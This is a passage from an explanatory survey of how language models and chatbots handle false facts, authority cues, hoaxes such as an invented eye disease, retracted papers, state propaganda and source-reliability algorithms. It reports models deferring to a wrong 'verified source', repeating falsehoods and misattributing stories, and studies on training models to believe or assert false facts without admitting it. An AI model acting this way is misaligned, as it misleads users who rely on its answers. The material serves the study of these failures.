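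Labeling a statement as false only partly prevents a model from learning it. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage of training. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model had learned more from "is" than from "is not". But when they asked for a fact about the person, such as where they had lived, "is" had no advantage. Training a model on a denial that two things are the same may therefore still lead it to associate them.

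Developers may also want models to accept new facts from the prompt without being retrained for each one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that follow from a fact stated in its instructions, with about 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs held up less well against repeated objections than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

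Training a model on false claims can have side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used 12 facts on which a model strongly preferred the true answer. One set of training examples told the model to give a false answer and never admit that it was false. Another described a coherent world in which that answer was true. The first set made the model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers didn't want, and the second had an effect of a different size. So the same falsehood can have different effects depending on how the training text presents it. *Knowingly Wrong* also points out that a genuine update looks like a false fact to a model whose knowledge is out of date, so developers can't avoid the problem just by training on true statements.

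### A note from a verified source

Many finished models defer strongly to source labels. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, first with no endorsement and then with a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. They counted a flip when a model switched from the correct answer to the wrong one. In a separate comparison, a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed the same wrong answers.

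| Model | Correct answers flipped by the verified source | Effect of user compared with source |
|---|---:|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% as large |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% as large |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% as large |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% as large |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | User slightly reduced errors |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | Neither increased errors |

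Gemini is the clear exception, with the lowest flip rate of the eight models. The program that read the answers could interpret only 77% of its replies, the lowest share for any model, but even if Gemini had followed the source in every unreadable reply, its flip rate would have been under a third and still the lowest. Grok and GPT-5.4 almost never gave in to the user but still followed the source, so testing them only for sycophancy would have missed this deference.

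The wording of the note mattered too. Gemma gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged suggestion and 21% after a confident one, but 66% or more when the note mentioned a verified source. Every version named the same answer, so the difference can't come from Gemma merely repeating it.

A high flip rate doesn't by itself show that a model trusts the source too much. Qwen answered about 75% of the questions correctly without help. If a verified source were right 95% of the time, the earlier formula for conflicts between a document and memory gives a probability of 0.83 that the source is right when it disagrees with Qwen. Qwen should then follow the source unless it has reason to be unusually sure of its own answer. Flips on questions the model knows well would be stronger evidence of too much trust, but the flip rates don't separate these questions from lucky guesses.

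### Source and user signals inside the model

Kumar and Chopra compared models' internal activity in response to endorsements from a source and from a user, to find out whether models treat the two as the same thing. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, or vectors. They averaged these vectors over many prompts with a wrong endorsement from a source, then subtracted the average for prompts with no endorsement. The *source direction* is this difference scaled to a length of 1. They calculated a *user direction* in the same way.

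They could then remove a direction while the model answered:

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* is the model's original vector, *v* is the direction and *α* sets how much to remove. The product *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), setting *α* to 1 removes everything along *v* and leaves (0, 4).

If source deference and sycophancy used the same signal, removing the direction for either one should reduce both. The table shows how the share of wrong answers changed, in percentage points.

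| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorses the wrong answer | When a user endorses it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop these models from following a wrong source, while removing the source direction did much more. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction also reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are therefore most clearly separate in Qwen and GPT-OSS.

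As a control, the researchers removed a direction linked to the models' general assistant persona. This had almost no effect in the three models above, but in OLMo-2 it reduced source deference by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. They therefore left OLMo-2 out of their conclusion.

The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 or more. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part encodes who. If *s* is the average shift that a source's endorsement produces and *u* is the shift from a user's, the shared part is *m* = (*s* + *u*)/2. To test the remaining part separately, they took *s* − *u* and removed its component along *m*. Pushing a model's activity from source towards user along this direction, without changing the prompt, closed 55% to 61% of the gap between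 how often it followed sources and how often it followed users. Pushing the other way made models follow users more. This is the best evidence that the models represent who made a claim and use that information in accepting or rejecting it.

### Where the correct answer fades

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tracked the correct answer through a model's layers, using medical exam questions and the same four ranks of adviser as the earlier endorsement study by Mammen and colleagues. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a physician's wrong hint reduced accuracy to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy fell less with each step down in the adviser's rank, although every adviser gave the same wrong answer.

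Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier layers to show how probable each answer is at that point. They looked for the first layer after which the probability of the physician's answer stayed at least 0.05 above that of the correct one. This was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They call these late layers, but Llama has 32, so layer 17 is just past the middle. In Gemma, the wrong answer became more probable than the correct one when a physician suggested it, but not when the lower-ranked advisers did.

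Joswin and colleagues also trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' activity on prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts with one. In Gemma, on questions where the physician's hint changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

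These results don't establish that the correct answer was erased. A score far below chance means that the probe was reading the physician's answer where it had learned to find the model's own. As with the probes for numerical validity, a probe can be consistently wrong only if it is picking up information. The correct answer may survive in another form that these probes never learned to recognise, because they were trained only on prompts without hints. Training new probes on prompts with hints would test this.

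One of their examples suggests that the model does retain some of the knowledge. Gemma had to predict urine test results for a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin. In its written reasoning, it correctly worked out that acidity would rise and bicarbonate would fall. It then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate rises, so the hint had changed its answer but not the medical reasoning that should have determined it.

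### What steering proves about cause

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Steering can show whether a signal affects the answer by adding or removing the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Kumar and Chopra built an authority direction from prompts in which the source was right as well as prompts in which it was wrong. When they added it to prompts with no endorsement, 59% of OLMo-3.1's correct answers became wrong, along with 33% of GPT-OSS's, 19% of OLMo-2's and 16% of Qwen's. Random directions had almost no effect. The authority direction can therefore cause errors by itself, though it combines the presence of an endorsement with the endorsement's authority.

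The experiment by Joswin and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion. For each question, they subtracted the model's activity without a hint from its activity with the physician's hint, both taken just before the answer. Adding the difference back to the model without a hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. But this sum simply recreates the activity that the physician's hint had produced:

*h*(no hint) + [*h*(physician) − *h*(no hint)] = *h*(physician)

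That activity already contains the physician's answer, so the test shows where the answer is decided, but not that the researchers had isolated authority. Averaging these differences over all questions gave a direction that worked no better than a random one. Joswin and colleagues take this to mean that models have no general signal for trusting an authority more. Another possibility is that the averaging cancelled the signal they were measuring, since the hinted letter changes from question to question. Kumar and Chopra mostly took their averages from the words of the endorsement, where somebody always vouches for an answer, and that may be why their averaged directions worked.

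Removing a direction could also be a defence. Without its authority direction, Qwen followed the wrong source on 5% of trivia questions, down from 43%, while GPT-OSS fell only from 60% to 44%. In a separate test where the false endorsement was in a retrieved document, removing the source direction helped by 22 to 31 points in four models. The size of the benefit is uncertain. GPT-OSS still followed the wrong source on 73% of questions about everyday physical tasks in the main test but on only about 7% in another check, and the researchers didn't keep the individual answers from that check.

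None of these removal tests included sources that were right when the model was wrong. As with the correction that Mammen and colleagues tried, removal may therefore be making models sceptical of all sources instead of better at judging which ones are right.

Gemma-4 shows that an internal signal can mislead researchers if they don't test it by changing it. The model readily followed wrong sources, and the more authoritative a note sounded, the further the model's internal activity moved along the authority direction. But removing part of that direction lowered its error rate on trivia only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding the direction flipped 10.6% of its correct answers in the first run, but only 1.7% in a repeat with the same settings. The direction was almost the same whether the source was right or wrong, and close to one that separated prompts with any note from prompts without one. A developer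 monitoring it could detect that the prompt contained an endorsement, but could not tell whether Gemma would follow it.

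## Deployed assistants: audits and case reports

The assistant that people use is more than a model. It may also search the web, rank what it finds and follow instructions that its operator can change at any time. Auditors test the whole product by asking it questions and grading the answers. Their results apply to particular versions on particular dates, and companies have since replaced many of them.

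### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted to show students how a claim travels from the web into a chatbot. She also made up a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to rank both highly as sources. The team mentioned the disease in two blog posts, then put two papers on a preprint server, which hosts work that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

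The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. Its abstract looks ordinary. It gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 and describes a program that detects the condition with 92% accuracy. But the results section calls this accuracy impressive "as this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and other invented authors, followed on 6 May and described a trial on "fifty made-up individuals".

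Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports several answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some questions named the disease, and others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time. A viral thread later claimed ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with it. The newsletter aicentral pointed out this number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT gets in a day.

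In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). The article calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" but offers no new evidence for the disease. Osmanovic Thunström thinks that the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The 2035 glacier date had gained authority in the same way.

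*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and says that the editors no longer trust the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagree with the decision. The citation of the preprint on the fictitious disease suggests that the authors didn't read it carefully, since a careful reader would have known not to cite it. It doesn't show that anyone mismeasured the 250 patients, and the notice identifies no such error.

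The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026 because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content", according to *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). *Nature* had reported the hoax three days earlier, and several chatbots then began to answer correctly. Their correct answers are poor evidence that they now check claims better, because a search for bixonimania today brings up news stories and an encyclopedia article that call it a fake, and an assistant can be right by repeating them. Testing whether they have improved would require a new invented disease.

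### Scholarly format, missing rivals or failure to read

The chatbots may have accepted bixonimania as real because the preprints looked scholarly. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* quotes Mahmud Omar, who told *Nature* that errors increase when a text "looks professional and written as a doctor writes". His team had found that models accept false advice more often in hospital notes than in social media posts. But Osmanovic Thunström didn't test a second invented disease that appeared only in blogs, so her experiment can't show whether the scholarly format made a difference. The dates suggest that the format wasn't essential, because the first preprint went up on 26 April and any answers from earlier that month can only have drawn on the blog posts. Although she designed the demonstration around training data, the dates also make live web search a more likely route than training, because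 developers don't retrain a model within days.

Another explanation is that nothing contradicted the hoax. The word had no earlier use, so a search for it could return only the team's own pages, and a system that answers from its search results had no other source to check them against. But the lack of other sources was itself a clue. At 1 in 90,000, the disease would affect roughly 90,000 people worldwide, and a model trained on a lot of medical text might treat the lack of earlier reports as a warning sign. The second preprint accounts for this by calling the condition recently identified.

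Perhaps, instead, neither the chatbots nor the scientists read far enough. The jokes are in the body of the papers, so a chatbot would not see them if its retrieval system passed on only the abstract, just as it can miss the word "Errata" when a web page is split badly. But the abstracts also contain errors. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The second abstract mentions Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. It also divides fifty participants into two groups, while a table in the paper lists fifty in each.

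Of the three explanations, failure to read or check accounts for the most. The hoax was easy to repeat because there were no competing sources, but anyone who read the full text could have rejected it without one, and a careful reader of either abstract would have had reason to look further.

### Retracted papers

Most unsound papers contain no statement that they are made up. When a journal retracts one, it usually leaves the text unchanged and publishes the warning in a separate notice, so an assistant may have to look up the paper's status as well as read it.

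Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a 2025 study by Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his colleagues, who tested whether ChatGPT would mention such warnings unprompted. They gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious criticism, and asked it to rate the quality of each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a formal concern, and only five mentioned any controversy. The model gave most of the articles high scores.

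The model may have checked the content adequately and still given a high score, since an abstract seldom shows that someone invented the data. It failed to connect the article with its later history, which it may not have learned in training. Thelwall's team also took individual claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT whether they were true. It called them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false 1% of the time. Some of those favourable answers may be correct, because journals also retract papers for reasons, such as plagiarism, that don't affect the findings.

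In April 2026 Thelwall asked three open models with no web access whether articles had been retracted. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, GPT OSS 120B labelled 82% "not retracted", Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. When a model did identify a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles, as expected from models that labelled nearly every article "not retracted".

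Models also make the opposite mistake when an author has a bad reputation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, in 2025 Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots which of 132 papers had been retracted. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

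Boldt's history is a good reason to look up his papers, and a reader who had to guess would be right to suspect them more than others. But retractions are on record, and the chatbots were presenting guesses as answers. On these figures, at least a quarter of the Boldt papers they flagged were sound. In a second round three months later, some replies had softened to phrases such as "worth double-checking". This hedging is more useful than a false verdict if the user then checks, although Metze thinks it is useless in practice.

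Web access doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited of all and the five most recent. For each article, they twice asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, and twice asked whether the article had been retracted and why.

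| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted articles used without warning in overviews (of 15) | Answers whose grade changed when repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
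| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

The last three tools are made for researchers, and none of them handled any article correctly throughout. One possible reason is that they search collections in which an article and its retraction notice are separate items, so the tool finds a respectable-looking paper with no sign that it was retracted. The overview column needs careful reading because a tool could pass simply by not mentioning the article. Copilot did best in that column and still got only four articles fully right. Under the strict grading, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it had been retracted counted as wrong. ChatGPT 5 and Claude differ by only one of the 15 articles, but the gap between the general tools and the research tools is too consistent to dismiss.

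### State propaganda in chatbots and search summaries

Assistants did much better in a test with political falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines.

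An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise about the monastery.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed to most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing showed one for fewer than half, so Bing's poor result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

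NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search links, this time counting as failures only answers that didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the summaries failed more often. The rule favoured the search engines, since a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and one good link was enough to pass whether or not a user would have clicked on it. The comparison therefore understates the chatbots' lead over search, and the summaries may have done worse partly because they were held to a harder standard.

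Some answers repeated a false story first and raised doubts about it only later. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. This was a useful check, but the answer still led with the false story because it carried the magazine's name.

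Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Microsoft's Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company, so repeating them will reveal little about how Bing handles new falsehoods.

Other 2026 audits mostly fit these results. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, close to the failure rate in NPR's test. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, but mainly because they often declined to answer, which leaves a user uninformed but doesn't mean the chatbot believed the claim.

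The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) sounds more pessimistic. On 28 August it reported that multiple models had repeated misinformation about fake images, wars and royal quarrels, both before and after it published its own fact checks. The two findings are compatible, because if each of six chatbots fails a quarter of the time, independently of the others, two or more will fail on about 47% of questions. Full Fact's more worrying result is that a published correction did not always help. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers have found that adding fact checks to the training data can greatly improve models' answers. That takes time, and until then an assistant has to find and use the correction.

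### What assistants cite

NPR also checked the links, because an answer's accuracy doesn't show whether its sources are reliable. Chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled or state-aligned media about as often as search engines listed them. Claude's failed answers cited such sources more often than its successful ones did. The sources may have misled the model, or they may have been most of what was available on the harder questions. The second explanation is consistent with Wack's finding that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

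One false story claimed that eight million people in Taiwan, more than a third of the population, had signed an online petition against their president. ChatGPT noted that the figure seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited petition data, so its answer addressed both the source and the missing evidence. Copilot cited an article on AmigoNews.net that presented the story as fact. NewsGuard reports that the site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites run by employees of Chinese state media, according to a French government agency. The site's name doesn't show this connection, so an assistant that distrusted only the big state broadcasters would have missed it.

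High reliability ratings don't prevent the problem. In June 2025 several outlets, including the *Telegraph* (which NewsGuard scores at 75 out of 100 for reliability) and Australia's News.com.au (100), reported that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux replied that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. Cargolux had an interest in denying the story, but it also had the flight data. Chatbots repeated the outlets' claim as fact, and NewsGuard attributes this to the number of reports that filled the search results.

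The cargo plane case is a harder test than most state propaganda. When a false story appears mainly on Kremlin-aligned sites and established newsrooms correct it, an assistant can reject it by reputation alone. In the cargo plane case, the false claim came from trusted sources, so following reputation led to the wrong answer. A chatbot's score on propaganda therefore doesn't show how it will do when reputable sources are mistaken.

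A reliable source helps only if it supports the answer. NPR reported that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small share of those claims were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview can combine several pages and draw on related searches that the user never sees. An unsupported claim may still be true, as with the 8% of medical citations that have a major error.

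### Where in the system an error begins

An auditor usually sees the question, the answer and the links, but not the steps between them. Copilot could have cited AmigoNews for at least three reasons. Its search may have found no better page. It may have found one but ranked it too low to reach the model. Or the model may have received a better page and relied on AmigoNews anyway. Only the last would be a failure of the model to weigh its sources, but the answer would look the same in every case. An auditor can't tell from the links which one happened, because the page a product cites may not be the one that shaped its answer.

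Comparing a company's products doesn't settle it either. A chatbot and a search summary may differ in the model, the number of searches and the time allowed to answer, and NPR's test can't show which of these made the summaries worse. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, has found that chatbots usually give a better answer when the user asks them to look at the evidence again. This may be because the model reads more carefully the second time, or because it runs another search.

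An auditor would need the operator's record of which passages the search returned and which reached the model to locate the source of an error. The auditor could then give the model the same passages plus a better one. If the answer improved, the fault was mainly in search or ranking; otherwise, it was mainly in how the model weighed the passages. Thelwall's offline test and the experiments with fixed passages isolate single stages in this way, but they leave out the rest of the product.

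### Denying real events

Assistants can also reject true reports. In a well-known case from February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a user that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was not out yet, although it had been in cinemas for two months, and insisted that the year was still 2022. The model's training may have ended before the film's release, but an old preview page in its search results could also have misled it.

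Many chatbots used to avoid this mistake by declining to discuss recent events. In NewsGuard's audit of August 2024, they gave no answer to 31% of questions about false news stories. A year later, when they could search the live web, that share had fallen to zero, but they repeated falsehoods in 35% of their answers, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Perplexity debunked every false story in 2024 but repeated almost half in 2025, The Decoder reported, while Claude repeated 10%. Search gave the chatbots access to news from after their training, including false stories.

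Outdated knowledge still causes less obvious errors. For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of them repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. These errors can mislead someone claiming a benefit as badly as an open denial of the news would.

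The absence of an event from an assistant's training data counts against a report of it only if the data would have contained the event had it happened. A disease with 90,000 sufferers should have left some trace in the medical literature, so the lack of one was a reason to doubt bixonimania. Absence is not a good reason to deny recent news, such as the release of a film after the training data ended, because the data could not have included it.

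## Retrieval systems that estimate source reliability

Most retrieval systems rank pages by how well they match a question, so a false page can rank as high as a true one. Computer scientists have tried to correct this by scoring each source for reputation or reliability. The system then uses the scores to rank pages or to choose between conflicting answers.

PageRank, Google's link-based score, reflects reputation. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google point out that links mostly measure popularity. Gossip sites often have high PageRank, while some little-known sites are very accurate. They propose scoring sites by how accurate their facts are. This seems circular, because a system that could already identify correct facts would have little need for the sites.

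### How truth discovery works

*Truth discovery* is a family of algorithms that estimate the right answers and the sources' reliability together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, state its principle: a source that is often right earns a high reliability, and a claim with reliable supporters is more likely to be true. A typical algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every source the same weight.
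2. For each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the most weight in total.
3. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, and convert this into a new weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

For the conversion, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use a simple rule:

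Weight = (number of sources × reliability) − 1

With three sources, one that guesses among three possible answers is right a third of the time, and its weight is 0.

Suppose three websites give the opening years of six bridges.

| Bridge | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1902 | 1902 | 1903 |
| 2 | 1915 | 1915 | 1951 |
| 3 | 1921 | 1912 | 1921 |
| 4 | 1934 | 1935 | 1934 |
| 5 | 1948 | 1949 | 1984 |
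| 6 | 1960 | 1961 | 1961 |

On each of the first four bridges, one other site agrees with Site A, so Site A's years win in every round. The next table shows the results for the other two bridges.

| Round | Weights of A, B and C | Bridge 5 | Bridge 6 | New reliability of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Three-way tie | 1961 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 1948 | 1961 | 0.83, 0.50, 0.50 |
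| 3 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1948 | 1960 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 |

In round 1, the algorithm leaves out the tied bridge and finds that A is right on four of the other five. A's extra weight breaks the tie in round 2. In round 3, A outweighs B and C together, 1.5 to 1.0, so the answer for bridge 6 changes to 1960. Nothing changes in round 4.

The survey by Li and colleagues counts this ability to overrule a majority as an important advantage over simple voting. But nobody has checked the facts about any of the bridges. A's agreement with other sites on four bridges is some evidence that it is reliable, but the rise in its score from 0.80 to 1.00 adds none, because by then the algorithm was scoring A against answers that A's own claims had determined. The simulated agents of Merdes and colleagues made a similar mistake when they judged a source by beliefs that had come partly from that source.

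### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues applied this idea to the web. They used 16 programs that read pages and extract facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Their method works with probabilities instead of picking a winner in each round. If a page has accuracy *A* and there are *n* possible wrong answers, the page's vote for its own answer is:

Vote = ln[*nA* / (1 − *A*)]

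The probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of its votes. In the paper's example, four pages list Obama's nationality as American and two list it as Kenyan. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, each vote is worth about 2.7. The totals are 10.8 and 5.4, which give probabilities of 0.995 and 0.004. The method then resets each page's accuracy to the average probability of its claims and repeats the calculation.

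Extraction programs also make mistakes, far more often than the pages do. In the example, five programs of varying quality read eight pages, two of which don't mention Obama's nationality. Together, the programs report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Treating every report as a separate source would produce a tie. It might also lower the reliability estimate for an accurate page because a poor program had misread it.

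Dong and colleagues therefore estimate separately whether a page really makes a claim. For each program, they estimate *R*, the chance that it reports a claim the page makes, and *Q*, the chance that it reports a claim the page doesn't make. A report adds ln(*R*/*Q*) to the log-odds that the claim is on the page, and a missing report adds ln[(1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)], which is usually negative. One of the pages says "Kenya", but a poor program reads it as "USA". That report adds only 0.4, while the absence of the same report from the other four programs subtracts 9.8. Starting from even odds, the chance that the page says "USA" is below one in ten thousand. The page's accuracy then depends on what it probably says:

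Accuracy = sum of [P(page makes claim) × P(claim is true)] / sum of P(page makes claim)

The team ran the method on 2.8 billion triples and scored 119 million pages. On 2,000 random websites, the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. The researchers also read ten claims from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 sites failed because their facts were trivial, like those of a Hindi film site that mainly stated that its films were in Hindi. None failed because of false facts. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by correctness.

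The method still benefited from an outside authority, a large database of facts called Freebase. Basing each source's starting accuracy on its agreement with Freebase, rather than starting every source at 0.8, lowered the average squared error of the method's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Separating page errors from extraction errors had lowered it less, from 0.131 to 0.105. But the researchers also used Freebase to decide which claims were true, so part of the larger gain may just be closer agreement with Freebase.

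### Asking each source separately

Hwang and colleagues applied truth discovery to language models in Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG). Ordinary retrieval pools all documents, so one prolific bad source can fill the model's input. RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate and has the model answer a set of test questions using one source at a time. It discards answers that the documents don't support, groups answers that mean the same thing, and runs the algorithm from the bridge example to give each source a weight. When a user asks a question, RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable until four have given a relevant answer, then takes a weighted vote.

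The researchers tested it on three sets of trivia and search questions, using 200 questions from each set to estimate reliability and 1,400 for the test. They built artificial sources that each covered 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows the accuracy of a small Llama 3 model on one question set with nine sources.

| Bad sources | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
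|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG does almost as well as a system given the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources are bad. It can do this because each bad source picked its wrong answer independently from nine options. On an average question, the right answer gets 1.5 votes and the wrong ones share 3.9, or about 0.4 each. Hwang and colleagues didn't test what happens when the bad sources all give the same wrong answer. That answer would have won by 3.9 votes to 1.5, and the algorithm would have rated those sources as reliable.

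They also tried the method on real claims, using Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X. The estimated reliabilities were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, and the actual shares of true claims were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news results may well have included fact checks of the same statements. The researchers expect more difficulty with specialised topics, where there are fewer sources to check a claim against.

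### Credibility labels and scaled attention

Other systems take credibility scores as given and try to make the model use them. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. The label starts from how well the document matches the question, drops if the document is old, and can't be higher than the rating of its source.

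Models made limited use of these labels until the researchers trained them to use them more. To create training examples, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a question, labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. The main test of misinformation had 480 multiple-choice news questions, and in its hardest version three-quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models. A Mistral model answered 20.4% of questions correctly without labels and 31.5% with them, while a version trained to use labels reached 61.3%.

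The researchers gave every fake a low label because they knew it was fake. The test therefore measures whether a model follows accurate labels, which a real system would first have to produce. On a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, replacing automatic labels with ones that marked the passages containing the evidence raised one trained model's score from 34.0% to 62.6%.

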